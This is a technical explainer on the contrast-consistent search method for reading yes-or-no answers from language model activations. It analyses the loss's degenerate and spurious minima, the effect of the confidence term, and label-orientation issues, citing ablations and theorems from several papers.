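# Trivial and spurious minima of the contrast-consistent search loss

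## What is contrast-consistent search, and what does its loss measure?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for getting yes-or-no answers from a language model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while turning input text into output text. Most such methods need questions with known answers, but CCS needs only the questions. It trains a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, so that its outputs behave as probabilities of truth should. The probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 1, and one of the two should be close to 0. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method.

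A model that learns to imitate human text will also learn to repeat human misconceptions. If people instead reward the model for text they rate highly, it can end up producing errors that the raters can't catch. More labels only help while humans can label correctly, so Burns and colleagues wanted a signal that depends neither on human labels nor on what the model writes.

Alignment researchers call the wider problem eliciting latent knowledge. Vikrant Varma of Google DeepMind illustrated it in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. In his example, a model predicts the next frame of a video, but somebody has tricked the camera. The predicted frame will look normal because the camera feed will too. But a very good predictor may well represent the trickery internally, and the goal is to extract that knowledge.

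CCS relies on a premise about truth instead of labels. Burns and colleagues hold that truth has consistency properties which "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". If so, a search for anything with those properties should mostly find truth. The case for the method depends heavily on this premise, which is a guess about what language models represent. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, note that one would expect any binary variable to have the same basic consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, reject the premise outright.

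CCS also assumes that some direction in activation space separates true inputs from false ones well enough that a probe trained with labels would succeed. Burns and colleagues think this requires the model to be able to evaluate whether an input is true, and to actually do so while processing it. They say it isn't clear when that holds.

### From a question to two probabilities

Take the question "Are cats mammals?". The first step is to write it out twice, once with each answer:

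- x+ is "Are cats mammals? Yes"
- x- is "Are cats mammals? No"

These two texts form a contrast pair. One is true and the other is false, but the procedure does not use information about which is which. Any two mutually exclusive answers work, so the pair for a film review can end in "positive" and "negative".

Next, the language model processes both texts with its weights frozen. Each layer holds a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), and CCS keeps the last token's vector from one chosen layer. Because the answer is at the end of the text, this vector can reflect both the question and the answer. Burns and colleagues use the last layer by default. Farquhar and colleagues mostly use layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The vectors for the two texts are written φ(x+) and φ(x-).

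Then comes normalisation, which is meant to take out the uninteresting difference that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No":

h(x+) = φ(x+) − μ+

h(x-) = φ(x-) − μ-

Here μ+ is the mean of the "Yes" vectors over all questions, and μ- is the mean of the "No" vectors. Burns and colleagues also rescale the vectors, but consider this less essential.

The probe turns each normalised vector into a number between 0 and 1:

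p(x) = σ(θ · h(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector θ has one weight for each entry of h(x), and b is a single number. θ defines a direction, and the product θ · h(x) gives the position of the text along it. The sigmoid function σ maps that position into the range from 0 to 1. p(x) is meant to be the probability that the text x is true.

That gives two estimates of the chance that "Yes" is the right answer, namely p(x+) and 1 − p(x-). They needn't agree exactly, so CCS averages them:

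p̃ = ½ [p(x+) + (1 − p(x-))]

An average above 0.5 counts as "Yes" and anything else as "No". This rule is the induced classifier, and the reported accuracy of CCS is the accuracy of this rule.

### The loss

Training has to find θ and b without ever comparing p̃ with a correct answer. It minimises a sum of two terms instead. For a single question they are:

consistency loss = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x-))]² = [p(x+) + p(x-) − 1]²

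confidence loss = min{p(x+), p(x-)}²

The CCS loss is the sum of the consistency and confidence terms, averaged over all the questions. Burns and colleagues added the confidence term because a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything is perfectly consistent. They also interpret this term as the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false. The confidence term isn't enough on its own either, because it is zero for a probe that assigns both answers a probability of 0.

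Some values for the cat question:

| p(x+) | p(x-) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum | Averaged answer p̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The first probe is nearly ideal. The second rates both "cats are mammals" and its denial as probably true, so both terms of the loss penalize it, although its averaged answer is still barely "Yes". The third is consistent but useless, and only the confidence term penalizes it.

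Because 1 − σ(z) equals σ(−z), the consistency loss is zero exactly when the probe's input to the sigmoid is z for one text and −z for the other. Schouten and Bloem describe this geometrically: the two texts must lie on opposite sides of the probe's dividing plane and at equal distances from it. The confidence loss shrinks as at least one of them moves further out on the "false" side. So the loss measures how symmetrically and how widely a direction splits the two halves of each pair. The subject of the texts and the facts about it affect the loss only through what the language model has put into the two vectors.

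The minimisation is ordinary gradient descent from a random starting point, and different starting points can lead to different probes. In their 2022 paper, Burns and colleagues ran it ten times and reported the accuracy of the probe with the lowest loss, which can be selected without labels. Farquhar and colleagues wanted to see how robust the method is, so they reported the spread of accuracies across all 50 of their starting points.

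### Which end is "true"

Swapping the two probabilities in the first row of the table, so that p(x+) is 0.1 and p(x-) is 0.9, leaves the consistency loss at 0 and the confidence loss at 0.01. But the averaged answer is now 0.1, which classifies the claim that cats are mammals as false.

This swap is always possible, because reversing the sign of b and of every weight in θ turns each output p into 1 − p. Where the two outputs add up to 1, the loss doesn't change. Training can therefore produce a probe that sorts the questions perfectly but puts the labels "yes" and "no" on the wrong groups, because this mistake doesn't affect the loss.

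In practice, people use labels to choose the orientation. Burns and colleagues compute test-set accuracy under both orientations and report the higher figure. Farquhar and colleagues do the same and call the step truth-disambiguation. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, pick the orientation with the higher AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a hallucination-detection benchmark that includes CCS as a baseline, uses its training labels to orient the CCS score but not to train the probe.

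In an appendix, Burns and colleagues sketch a method that could, in principle, identify without labels which of the probe's two groups is the "false" one. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one of them must be false, so the compound statement "both are true" must also be false. The group the probe puts that compound in is therefore the "false" group. The method works only if the model also represents the truth of compound statements, and the main evaluations don't use it.

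Under the better-of-two rule, no reported accuracy can fall below 50%, and a probe that gets 30% of the answers right is reported as 70% accurate. Random guessing also scores slightly above 50% on average, because the rule keeps the better of the two orientations. On a test set of 400 questions, the usual size in the 2022 experiments, the average is about 52%.

A CCS probe can score below chance only if its orientation stays fixed from one test to the next. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), 70 of 100 CCS runs reached at least 90% accuracy on generic questions with no conversation before them. After longer conversations, those probes often classified even generic factual questions worse than chance. Choosing the orientation again for each test would have made some of those failures look like successes.

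### The comparison methods and the 2022 results

Judging whether the loss contributes anything requires comparing it with methods that don't use it. Burns and colleagues provide one, called contrastive representation clustering with the top principal component (CRC-TPC). For each question, it takes the difference h(x+) − h(x-). The two texts are almost identical except that one is true and the other false, so the hope is that this difference mainly reflects truth. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which the differences vary most, and the method answers each question according to whether its difference is positive or negative along that direction.

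Farquhar and colleagues add k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that sorts the same differences into two groups, each around a centre. Like CCS, neither CRC-TPC nor k-means determines which side corresponds to "true".

The usual ceiling is logistic regression, a supervised linear classifier whose input is the two concatenated vectors of each pair. It gives a rough idea of how much a linear method could extract from these activations with labels. Farquhar and colleagues use an untrained probe with random weights as a floor.

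The 2022 paper also compares CCS with a zero-shot baseline, which asks the model the question and takes whichever label it gives the higher probability. Models often give one label a higher probability regardless of the question, so the calibrated version shifts the threshold until each label is chosen half the time. This suits these experiments because Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in their datasets.

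They tested six models on ten datasets, covering sentiment, news topics, textual entailment, story completion, question answering and physical common sense, with about nine prompt wordings per dataset. The averages leave out one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Accuracies for the remaining five, in per cent:

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | CRC-TPC | Logistic regression (labels) |
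|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Mean | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

CCS's headline accuracy was 71.2%, against 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot. It was surprising at the time that a method with no labels and no access to the model's outputs could get anywhere near that. T5 accounts for most of the four-point gain, and without it the average advantage drops to just under two points. CCS also had its orientation chosen with the test labels, while the zero-shot baseline did not. CCS is more than 12 points below the labelled ceiling and within about one point of CRC-TPC, which has no consistency or confidence loss.

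Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe has found something distinct from the model's outputs, so Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models. They began each prompt with a series of absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is decent evidence that the probe doesn't just copy the output. It is weaker evidence that a model's knowledge can still be detected when the model lies, because a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may come from the strangeness of the prompt.

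Burns and colleagues also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the others. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, 0.6 points higher than the average for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. They take this as a sign that models may have a representation of truth that isn't tied to one task. The result is evidence against the idea that each probe picks up some quirk of its own dataset. But if the better-of-two rule applies to each test set separately, as their description suggests, a direction that means "true" on one dataset and "false" on another would still appear to transfer well.

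Internal Coherence Maximization, a newer label-free method, has since outperformed CCS. It searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), CCS scored 67% against the newer method's 77% on checking solutions to school maths problems, 63% against 90.9% on questions about common misconceptions, and 53% against 68% on judging which of two chatbot responses is more helpful and harmless. The CCS scores are the best across all layers and both orientations, so the 53% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

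## Does the confidence term remove the 0.5-everywhere solution?

The confidence term removes the 0.5-everywhere solution for practical purposes. The best constant output becomes 0.4, which is just as uninformative, but training moves away from it because almost any small dependence on the activations lowers the loss further, not because constant outputs have a high loss.

If the loss has only the consistency term, a probe that outputs 0.5 everywhere has a loss of exactly zero. Schouten and Bloem, whose probes have no bias b, describe two ways a probe can do this on the training data. Either all the weights in θ are zero, or θ is at right angles to every activation vector in that data. A nonzero θ of the second kind always exists when there are fewer training texts than entries in an activation vector. Llama-2-7b, the model they study, has 4,096 entries per vector, so there is at least one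 such direction for any training set of fewer than 2,048 pairs. A probe pointing that way outputs 0.5 on all its training texts but could output anything on new ones.

As Burns and colleagues note, the confidence loss alone has a degenerate solution too, a probe that outputs 0 everywhere. A linear probe gets arbitrarily close to this with zero weights and a very negative bias b. The all-zero probe has a consistency loss of (0 + 0 − 1)² = 1, so the sum of the two terms rules it out, but constant outputs between 0 and 0.5 still need to be checked.

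### The loss of a constant output

Suppose the probe outputs the same number k for every text. Then p(x+) and p(x-) are both k, and the loss for every question is

L(k) = (2k − 1)² + k² = 5k² − 4k + 1 = 5(k − 0.4)² + 0.2

At k = 0.5 this is 0.25, as before. The last form of the expression shows that the minimum is 0.2, at k = 0.4. There, inconsistency adds 0.04 to the loss, because the probe's two probabilities sum to only 0.8, and lack of confidence adds 0.16. So the confidence term moves the best constant output from 0.5 only to 0.4.

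This move lowers the loss by a fifth but doesn't change any answers. For a constant probe the averaged answer is ½[k + (1 − k)], which is 0.5 for every k, so the induced classifier outputs "No" for every question both before and after the move.

A probe with an average loss above 0.2 does worse on its own training objective than one that ignores its input. Some trained probes exceed 0.2 on new questions.

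### The symmetric confidence loss

It is odd for the best constant to be below 0.5, since nothing in the problem favours low probabilities over high ones. Farquhar and colleagues trace this to the confidence term, which looks for outputs near 0 and ignores outputs near 1. They replace it with the symmetric confidence loss:

symmetric confidence loss = min{p(x+), p(x-), 1 − p(x+), 1 − p(x-)}²

An output near 1 now counts as confident too. For constant outputs the two versions compare as follows:

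| Constant k | Consistency loss | Total with original confidence loss | Total with symmetric confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With the correction, there are two best constants (0.4 and 0.6) instead of one, each with a loss of 0.2. The correction removes the downward bias but does not raise the loss of the uninformative solutions.

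The correction changes the loss only when p(x+) and p(x-) add up to more than 1, in which case the symmetric loss is lower. For example, the probe from the earlier table that gave 0.9 and 0.8 to the two claims about cats had a confidence loss of 0.64. Under the symmetric version this falls to 0.01, because 0.9 is close to 1, and only the consistency term is left to penalise the contradiction. That seems right, because the original confidence loss penalises a probe for affirming both answers but not for denying both, and it's hard to see why one contradiction should be penalised more than the other.

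The symmetric version also ensures that swapping true and false, by reversing the signs of θ and b, leaves the loss unchanged for every probe, not only for probes whose two outputs add up to 1.

Both versions remain in use. Schouten and Bloem adopted the symmetric one. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) and *OpenHalDet* give the original formula, so 0.4 is the single best constant output for their probes.

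### Can training get stuck at a constant?

The best constant output is 0.4, but it is a local minimum only if letting the output vary slightly with the input cannot lower the loss. An elementary calculation using only the definitions above settles this, though it is not a published result.

Start with all weights at zero and b chosen so that the output is 0.4 everywhere. Now add a small weight vector θ. Write u+ = θ · h(x+) and u- = θ · h(x-) for the projections of the two normalised activations. The slope of the sigmoid where its output is 0.4 is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so to first order

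p(x+) ≈ 0.4 + 0.24 u+ and p(x-) ≈ 0.4 + 0.24 u-

Put these into the consistency loss and drop the squares of small quantities:

[−0.2 + 0.24(u+ + u-)]² ≈ 0.04 − 0.096(u+ + u-)

The confidence loss depends on the smaller of the two outputs:

[0.4 + 0.24 min(u+, u-)]² ≈ 0.16 + 0.192 min(u+, u-)

The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the distance between them, so the last term equals 0.096(u+ + u-) − 0.096|u+ − u-|. When the two losses are added, the terms in u+ + u- cancel. Averaged over the questions, what remains is

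L ≈ 0.2 − 0.096 × mean of |u+ − u-|

The mean of an absolute value can't be negative, and it is zero only if θ gives the two halves of every pair the same projection. The constant 0.4 is therefore not a local minimum, because any direction that separates at least some of the pairs lowers the loss. The opposite direction lowers it too, since the sign of the difference doesn't matter.

For a pair with u+ = 0.1 and u- = −0.1, the approximation gives 0.2 − 0.096 × 0.2 = 0.1808, and the exact loss is 0.1814.

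The same argument works from other constants k. At k = 0.4, the sum terms cancel within each pair. At other values they don't, but centring the activations makes u+ and u- each average to zero over the questions, so the sum terms vanish from the mean. Starting from 0.5, the original loss changes by −0.125 times the mean of |u+ − u-|. Without centring, the probe could also escape the constant solution by using the answer word alone.

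Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step, doesn't make the constant solution a minimum either. Its usual form corresponds to a penalty on the squared length of θ. When θ is small enough, this penalty is negligible next to the reduction in loss, which is proportional to the length itself.

There are two exceptions. The first is when h(x+) and h(x-) are identical for every question. Each question's loss is then 5(p − 0.4)² + 0.2, and the best possible probe is the constant 0.4. This could happen through a mistake in the set-up. Some of the models in the 2022 experiments have an encoder, which reads the input, and a separate decoder, which produces the output. When Burns and colleagues took activations from the encoder, they had to include the candidate answer in its input, because otherwise the encoder would have received the same input for both halves of a pair.

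The second exception is a start at exactly zero weights. There p(x+) and p(x-) are tied on every question, so the smaller-of-the-two function in the confidence loss has a kink. If the software breaks every tie the same way, the gradient for θ over the full training set is a multiple of an average of centred activations, which is zero. Gradient descent would then leave θ at zero, even though moving it in any useful direction would lower the loss. In practice nobody starts there. Burns and colleagues begin from a random vector of length 1, and Farquhar and colleagues draw each weight at random and set only b to zero.

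So if a trained probe outputs a constant, the cause is probably a fault in the data or the software, not a minimum of the loss. *OpenHalDet*, for instance, returns a score of 0.5 whenever the probe hasn't been fitted or the computation fails.

### Where the escape leads

Among vectors θ of a given small length, the loss falls fastest along the one with the largest mean |θ · (h(x+) − h(x-))|, which is the direction in which the two halves of a pair are farthest apart on average. This expression doesn't include the correct answers, so the steepest way out of the 0.5-everywhere solution is towards whatever most separates the pairs, whether or not that is truth. CRC-TPC uses nearly the same criterion, except that it maximises the mean squared difference instead of the mean absolute difference.

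The push weakens when the two texts of a pair also have a large shared component. If a direction moves both texts by the same amount u, the difference is zero and the loss rises by about 0.288u². A direction with a small difference and a large shared component therefore lowers the loss only over a very short distance.

In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) gave a similar account for probes with weights of any fixed length. They argue that the loss favours a large separation between the two outputs, but that a large shared component pushes both inputs onto the same flat end of the sigmoid, where the outputs hardly differ. CCS should therefore balance large differences within pairs against small midpoints. To test this, they built a simpler loss from those two quantities and tuned their relative weight to match CCS. The resulting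 weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.63 with those of CCS, where 1 would mean the same direction. Separate CCS runs had an average similarity of 0.78 with one another, so the simpler loss captures much, but not all, of what CCS does.

A probe can be useful even if its outputs stay close to 0.5. Fry and colleagues point out that the averaged answer is above 0.5 exactly when θ · (h(x+) − h(x−)) is positive. Neither b nor the length of θ affects the sign of this product. A probe with tiny weights, whose outputs are all very close to 0.5, gives the same answers as one with weights a thousand times larger in the same direction.

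They also found such a case in practice when they trained probes on the encoder and decoder of UnifiedQA using BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The encoder probe's outputs looked much more confident, but its accuracy was 52.3%, against 97.8% for the decoder probe. They suggest not reading the outputs as probabilities. Outputs near 0.5 are also a poor sign of failure. The failure is outputs that don't vary between questions, and in a histogram these can look like outputs that are close to 0.5 but do vary.

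Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a check that gets closer to this. They train several probes from different starting points and discard any whose output barely varies across items, which requires no labels. The check is aimed at the constant labelling, where the probe confidently gives every question the same answer, but it would also discard a probe that outputs 0.5 everywhere. If the cut-off is too strict, it could discard an accurate probe with small weights.

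### Why the loss never reaches zero

Once a probe has found a direction that separates the pairs, it can keep lowering the loss by growing its weights. Take the ideal case, in which the inputs to the sigmoid are z for one text and −z for the other. The consistency loss is then zero, and only the confidence loss is left:

| Input z | Probability of the less likely answer | CCS loss |
|---|---|---|
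| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.143 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.00004 |

Doubling every weight moves z from 1 to 2. This changes no answers, yet the loss drops to about a fifth of its previous value. Because a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, the loss keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow, but no actual probe reaches it. Schouten and Bloem note that minimising the confidence loss completely would require infinite projections.

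In practice, the weights stop growing because of weight decay or because training ends. Burns et al. and Farquhar et al. both train for 1,000 passes through the data, but Farquhar et al. use a step size of 0.001 for Chinchilla and 0.01 for their other models. Two final losses may therefore differ partly because the weights grew by different amounts during training.

Gorbett and colleagues report a loss of about 0.0001 for probes that had settled on a constant labelling, and about 0.01 for probes that tracked truth. If those probes were perfectly consistent, the less likely answer would have a probability of about 1% in the first case and 10% in the second. Both losses are far below 0.2, the lowest loss a probe can reach by giving every input the same probability. A loss under 0.2 therefore rules out that solution, but it doesn't show that the probe has found anything useful.

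Larger weights are a risk when a direction separates the pairs imperfectly. If both texts of a pair fall on the same side of the probe's dividing plane, growing weights drive both outputs towards 0 or both towards 1. The symmetric loss for such a pair approaches 1 in either case, while the original loss approaches 1 if both outputs go to 0 and 2 if both go to 1. A probe with very large weights therefore has a higher loss than one that always outputs 0.4 once more than a fifth of the pairs fall on the same side. During training, the weights can stop growing before the loss gets that high. Training doesn't adjust the weights to new questions, however, so on those a probe can have a higher loss than a constant output while still getting most of the answers right.

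## What else does the confidence term do to the probe?

The confidence term also pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. Schouten and Bloem tested this on five datasets and found that most of the probe's accuracy above chance depended on the term.

Burns and colleagues added the confidence term to stop the probe from outputting 0.5 everywhere. If the term did nothing else, any other way of preventing that should work equally well. Schouten and Bloem tested this by dropping the term and blocking that solution by other means, and found that most of the probes were no longer accurate.

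### The ablation

This kind of test, which removes part of a method to see what that part contributed, is called an ablation. Schouten and Bloem had to block both ways their bias-free probe could output 0.5 on every training activation. The weight vector θ could be zero, or it could be nonzero but in the null space of the data, meaning at right angles to every training activation.

They blocked the zero vector by allowing only weight vectors of length 1, which doesn't limit the answers a probe can give.

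To keep the probe out of the null space, they used singular value decomposition. They stacked the training activations from both halves of every pair into one matrix and factored it as UΣVᵀ. If the matrix has rank r, the first r columns of V span all the training activations. They then trained the probe on each activation's r coordinates along those columns. Any nonzero θ in this smaller space has a nonzero projection for at least one training text.

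The experiment used layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, the symmetric confidence loss and 30 random starting points. Three of the datasets consist of short factual statements, about number comparisons, Spanish-English translations and the countries that cities are in. The other two are the Amazon and IMDb reviews from the 2022 experiments. Mean accuracies, in per cent:

| Dataset | Full CCS | Confidence only | Consistency only | Consistency, unit length | Consistency, no null space | Consistency, both fixes |
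|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 | 62 | 65 | 59 |
| Translations | 99 | 96 | 64 | 66 | 65 | 74 |
| Cities | 99 | 98 | 70 | 72 | 77 | 67 |
| Amazon | 93 | 94 | 67 | 65 | 72 | 64 |
| IMDb | 87 | 81 | 60 | 61 | 63 | 58 |
| Mean | 96 | 94 | 65 | 65 | 68 | 64 |

On IMDb, dropping the consistency term lowered accuracy from 87% to 81%, while dropping the confidence term lowered it to 60%. Without the confidence term but with both fixes, accuracy was 58%. The fixes didn't cause the low accuracy, because full CCS with both scored within a point of ordinary CCS on every dataset.

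The "confidence only" column is the more surprising one, because these probes averaged 94% without any reward for consistency. The original argument for CCS was that truth is consistent under negation, but adding the consistency loss raises the average by only about two points. For a probe without bias, the symmetric confidence loss of a pair depends only on the projection further from zero. Projections of 2 and −1.6 give the same loss as projections of 2 and 1.6, so the term doesn't reward putting the two texts on opposite sides of the dividing plane. The contrast pairs still matter in this condition, since the induced classifier compares the two halves of each pair.

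The result that confidence alone is nearly sufficient may not hold for the original version of CCS, though. The probe that Burns and colleagues used has a bias b, so it can represent the degenerate solution of the confidence loss.

### Why blocking the constant solution isn't enough

A probe can get a consistency loss of zero in many ways besides outputting 0.5 everywhere. The loss is zero whenever θ · (h(x+) + h(x-)) = 0 for every pair. Counting dimensions, which Schouten and Bloem's paper does not do, suggests how many directions satisfy this.

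With N training pairs there are N such equations. At most N − 1 are independent, because centring makes the sums add to zero over the dataset. The two halves of the pairs together normally span 2N − 2 dimensions, as long as the activation vectors have at least that many entries. Removing the null space therefore still leaves N − 1 dimensions of perfectly consistent directions. With 600 pairs, the usual training set in the 2022 experiments, 599 of the 1,198 dimensions are perfectly consistent.

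The consistency loss doesn't favour any of these directions over the others, so where training ends up depends largely on where it started. This fits the results. The accuracy of the consistency-only probes had a standard deviation of between 6 and 14 points across starting points, with or without the fixes, compared with zero to the nearest point for full CCS.

It also fits the level of accuracy. Fry and colleagues tested untrained random weight vectors on four models and five datasets, and these averaged 64%, close to the 65% for consistency alone, although the models differ and Fry and colleagues chose the better orientation on each test set. Random directions may beat 50% because truth accounts for much of the difference between the two halves of a pair, so even a poorly aligned direction picks up some of it. By itself, the consistency loss seems to improve little on a random direction,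 though these numbers don't show that it does nothing.

### The pull towards high variance

Schouten and Bloem explain that lowering the confidence loss requires at least one projection in each pair to be far from zero. If the length of θ is fixed, the only way to achieve this is to turn θ towards directions in which the activations are spread out, which are the top principal components of the data.

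To test this, they measured how much of each trained weight vector lies in the space of the first K principal components:

overlap = (length of the part of θ inside that space) / (length of θ)

The overlap is 0 when θ is perpendicular to all K components and 1 when θ lies in their span. For K = 1, it is the absolute cosine similarity between θ and the first component.

On IMDb, averaged over 30 starting points, probes trained on consistency alone had almost no overlap with the top components, and adding the confidence term increased the overlap. With the confidence term alone, the average cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.5, compared with about 0.01 for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions. The near-zero overlap for consistency alone is less informative, because a random starting vector would also have almost no overlap.

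Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, had already linked the CCS loss to variance. Write u+ and u- for the projections of the two texts, which centring gives a mean of zero. Then

Var(u+ − u-) = E[(u+)²] + E[(u-)²] − 2E[u+ u-]

The first two terms are large when projections are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term is large when the two projections have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. So a direction along which pair differences have high variance tends to have a low CCS loss.

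Laurito and colleagues add that a direction with little difference within pairs would fail at least the consistency condition. That is true if both projections are large and equal, but if both are close to zero, the two outputs are close to 0.5 and the consistency loss is close to its minimum. Only the confidence term penalises such a direction, which is why removing that term harms the probe so much.

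### Consistency relative to variance

Schouten and Bloem conclude that consistency means little along a direction where the activations barely vary. Two made-up directions show the problem:

| Direction | Projections of x+ and x- | Consistency loss | Symmetric confidence loss | Relative inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low variance | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.248 | 2 |
| High variance | 2 and −1.6 | 0.0024 | 0.014 | 0.02 |

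The low-variance direction doesn't separate the texts at all, but its consistency loss is about a hundredth of the other's. The last column divides the squared sum of the projections by the sum of their squares:

relative inconsistency = (u+ + u-)² / [(u+)² + (u-)²]

For a whole dataset, the ratio is the sum of the numerators over all pairs divided by the sum of the denominators. It is 0 if the projections in each pair are exact opposites and 2 if they are identical, and shrinking all the projections by the same factor doesn't change it. The high-variance direction is clearly better on this measure.

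In this account, the confidence term is a crude substitute for the ratio. It steers the probe away from directions that are consistent only because the data barely vary along them, but it does so by rewarding variance itself. Schouten and Bloem's eigenvalue methods, which are based on relative consistency, have no confidence term and come within a point of CCS's median accuracy on the five ablation datasets.

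Schouten and Bloem chose those datasets for the ablation because CCS already worked on them, so that agreement is weaker support than it sounds. On all five, the top principal component of the pair differences also comes within about a point of full CCS when the activations are from the answer token, so a pull towards high variance could do little harm there.

The pull towards variance doesn't simply turn the probe into the top component of the differences. On activations from the full stop after the answer, that component scores only 51–56% for comparisons, cities and Amazon, while a lower component scores 92–97%. CCS still reaches median accuracies of 92%, 98% and 93%. Two texts' activations can differ a lot along a direction because each varies widely and independently of the other, and the consistency loss penalises that. If this account is right, probes trained on confidence alone should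 often fail on full-stop activations. The ablation may not test this, because its accuracies appear to come from the answer token only.

All of this comes from one layer of one fairly small model, and the evidence from other models is indirect. Fry and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.17 between CCS probes and the top component of the pair differences, against 0.02 for random vectors. That suggests a real but modest pull toward that component, although Schouten and Bloem's components come from the activations themselves rather than the differences. Burns and colleagues also found that CCS sometimes does well after training on a single contrast pair. Requiring consistency on one pair rules out almost no directions, so in those cases the size of the difference within the pair probably had the most influence on the probe.

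### The cost

A reward for variance helps only if truth is among the high-variance features. Suppose a spurious feature gives projections of 3 and −3, while truth gives 1 and −1 for weights of the same length. Both are perfectly consistent, but the confidence loss is 0.002 for the spurious feature and 0.072 for truth. Tripling the weights would lower truth's loss to 0.002 as well, so the spurious feature's advantage is that training can reduce its loss faster and with less weight decay. Relative inconsistency is 0 for both features, so using it would remove this advantage but give no reason to pick truth.

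Two of the datasets that Schouten and Bloem left out of the ablation look like cases of this. On COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, the top component of the answer-token differences is right 54% of the time and the second component 71%. On RTE, a textual entailment dataset, the figures are 49% and 68%. CCS has median accuracies of 55% on COPA and 50% on RTE, so it usually misses a more accurate direction that has less variance. Knowing to choose the second component requires labels.

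In Schouten and Bloem's analysis of COPA, the most contrast-consistent direction appears to represent sentiment. For example, after "The host served dinner to his guests", the projection is high for the answer in which the guests went hungry and low for the one in which they were gracious.

Canavan and colleagues report a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They used political statements with separate, uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about correctness, CCS's answers agreed more with the political labels. Canavan and colleagues suggest that political leaning is the more salient feature, but they infer this from which labels the methods' answers matched. To test this directly, one would first measure the variance along both directions and then predict which one the probe will find.

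## Why can any yes-or-no labelling of the questions reach the same loss?

The CCS loss scores each question separately, and a confident "Yes" gets the same loss as an equally confident "No", whichever is right. Sentiment and political leaning are therefore only two of a huge number of labellings that can score as well as truth. Farquhar and colleagues made this precise in two theorems, one about perfect probes and one about the imperfect probes that training produces. In both theorems, a probe is any rule, linear or not, that gives each text a number from 0 to 1.

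### Theorem 1: every labelling has a zero-loss probe

Let h be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. h(q) = 1 might mean that the right answer to question q is "Yes", but it could just as well mean that the question has an odd number of letters. Now define a probe by

p(x+) = h(q) and p(x-) = 1 − h(q)

Theorem 1 states that this probe has the lowest possible loss and that its averaged answer is h(q) for every question. The proof consists of putting the two outputs into the definitions:

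consistency loss = [h + (1 − h) − 1]² = 0

confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

p̃ = ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h

The second line is zero because h is either 0 or 1, so either h or 1 − h is 0. Both losses are squares, so they can't be negative, and no probe can have a lower loss.

As an example, let h be 1 if a question begins with "Is" and 0 if it begins with "Are":

| Question | Right answer | h | p(x+) | p(x-) | CCS loss | Probe's answer |
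|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Are whales fish? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The probe gets two of the four questions right, which is no better than guessing, yet it has the lowest possible loss. Something similar could happen in practice. In a post about their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues warn that the questions in a real dataset might happen to begin with either "What" or "Why" without anybody noticing.

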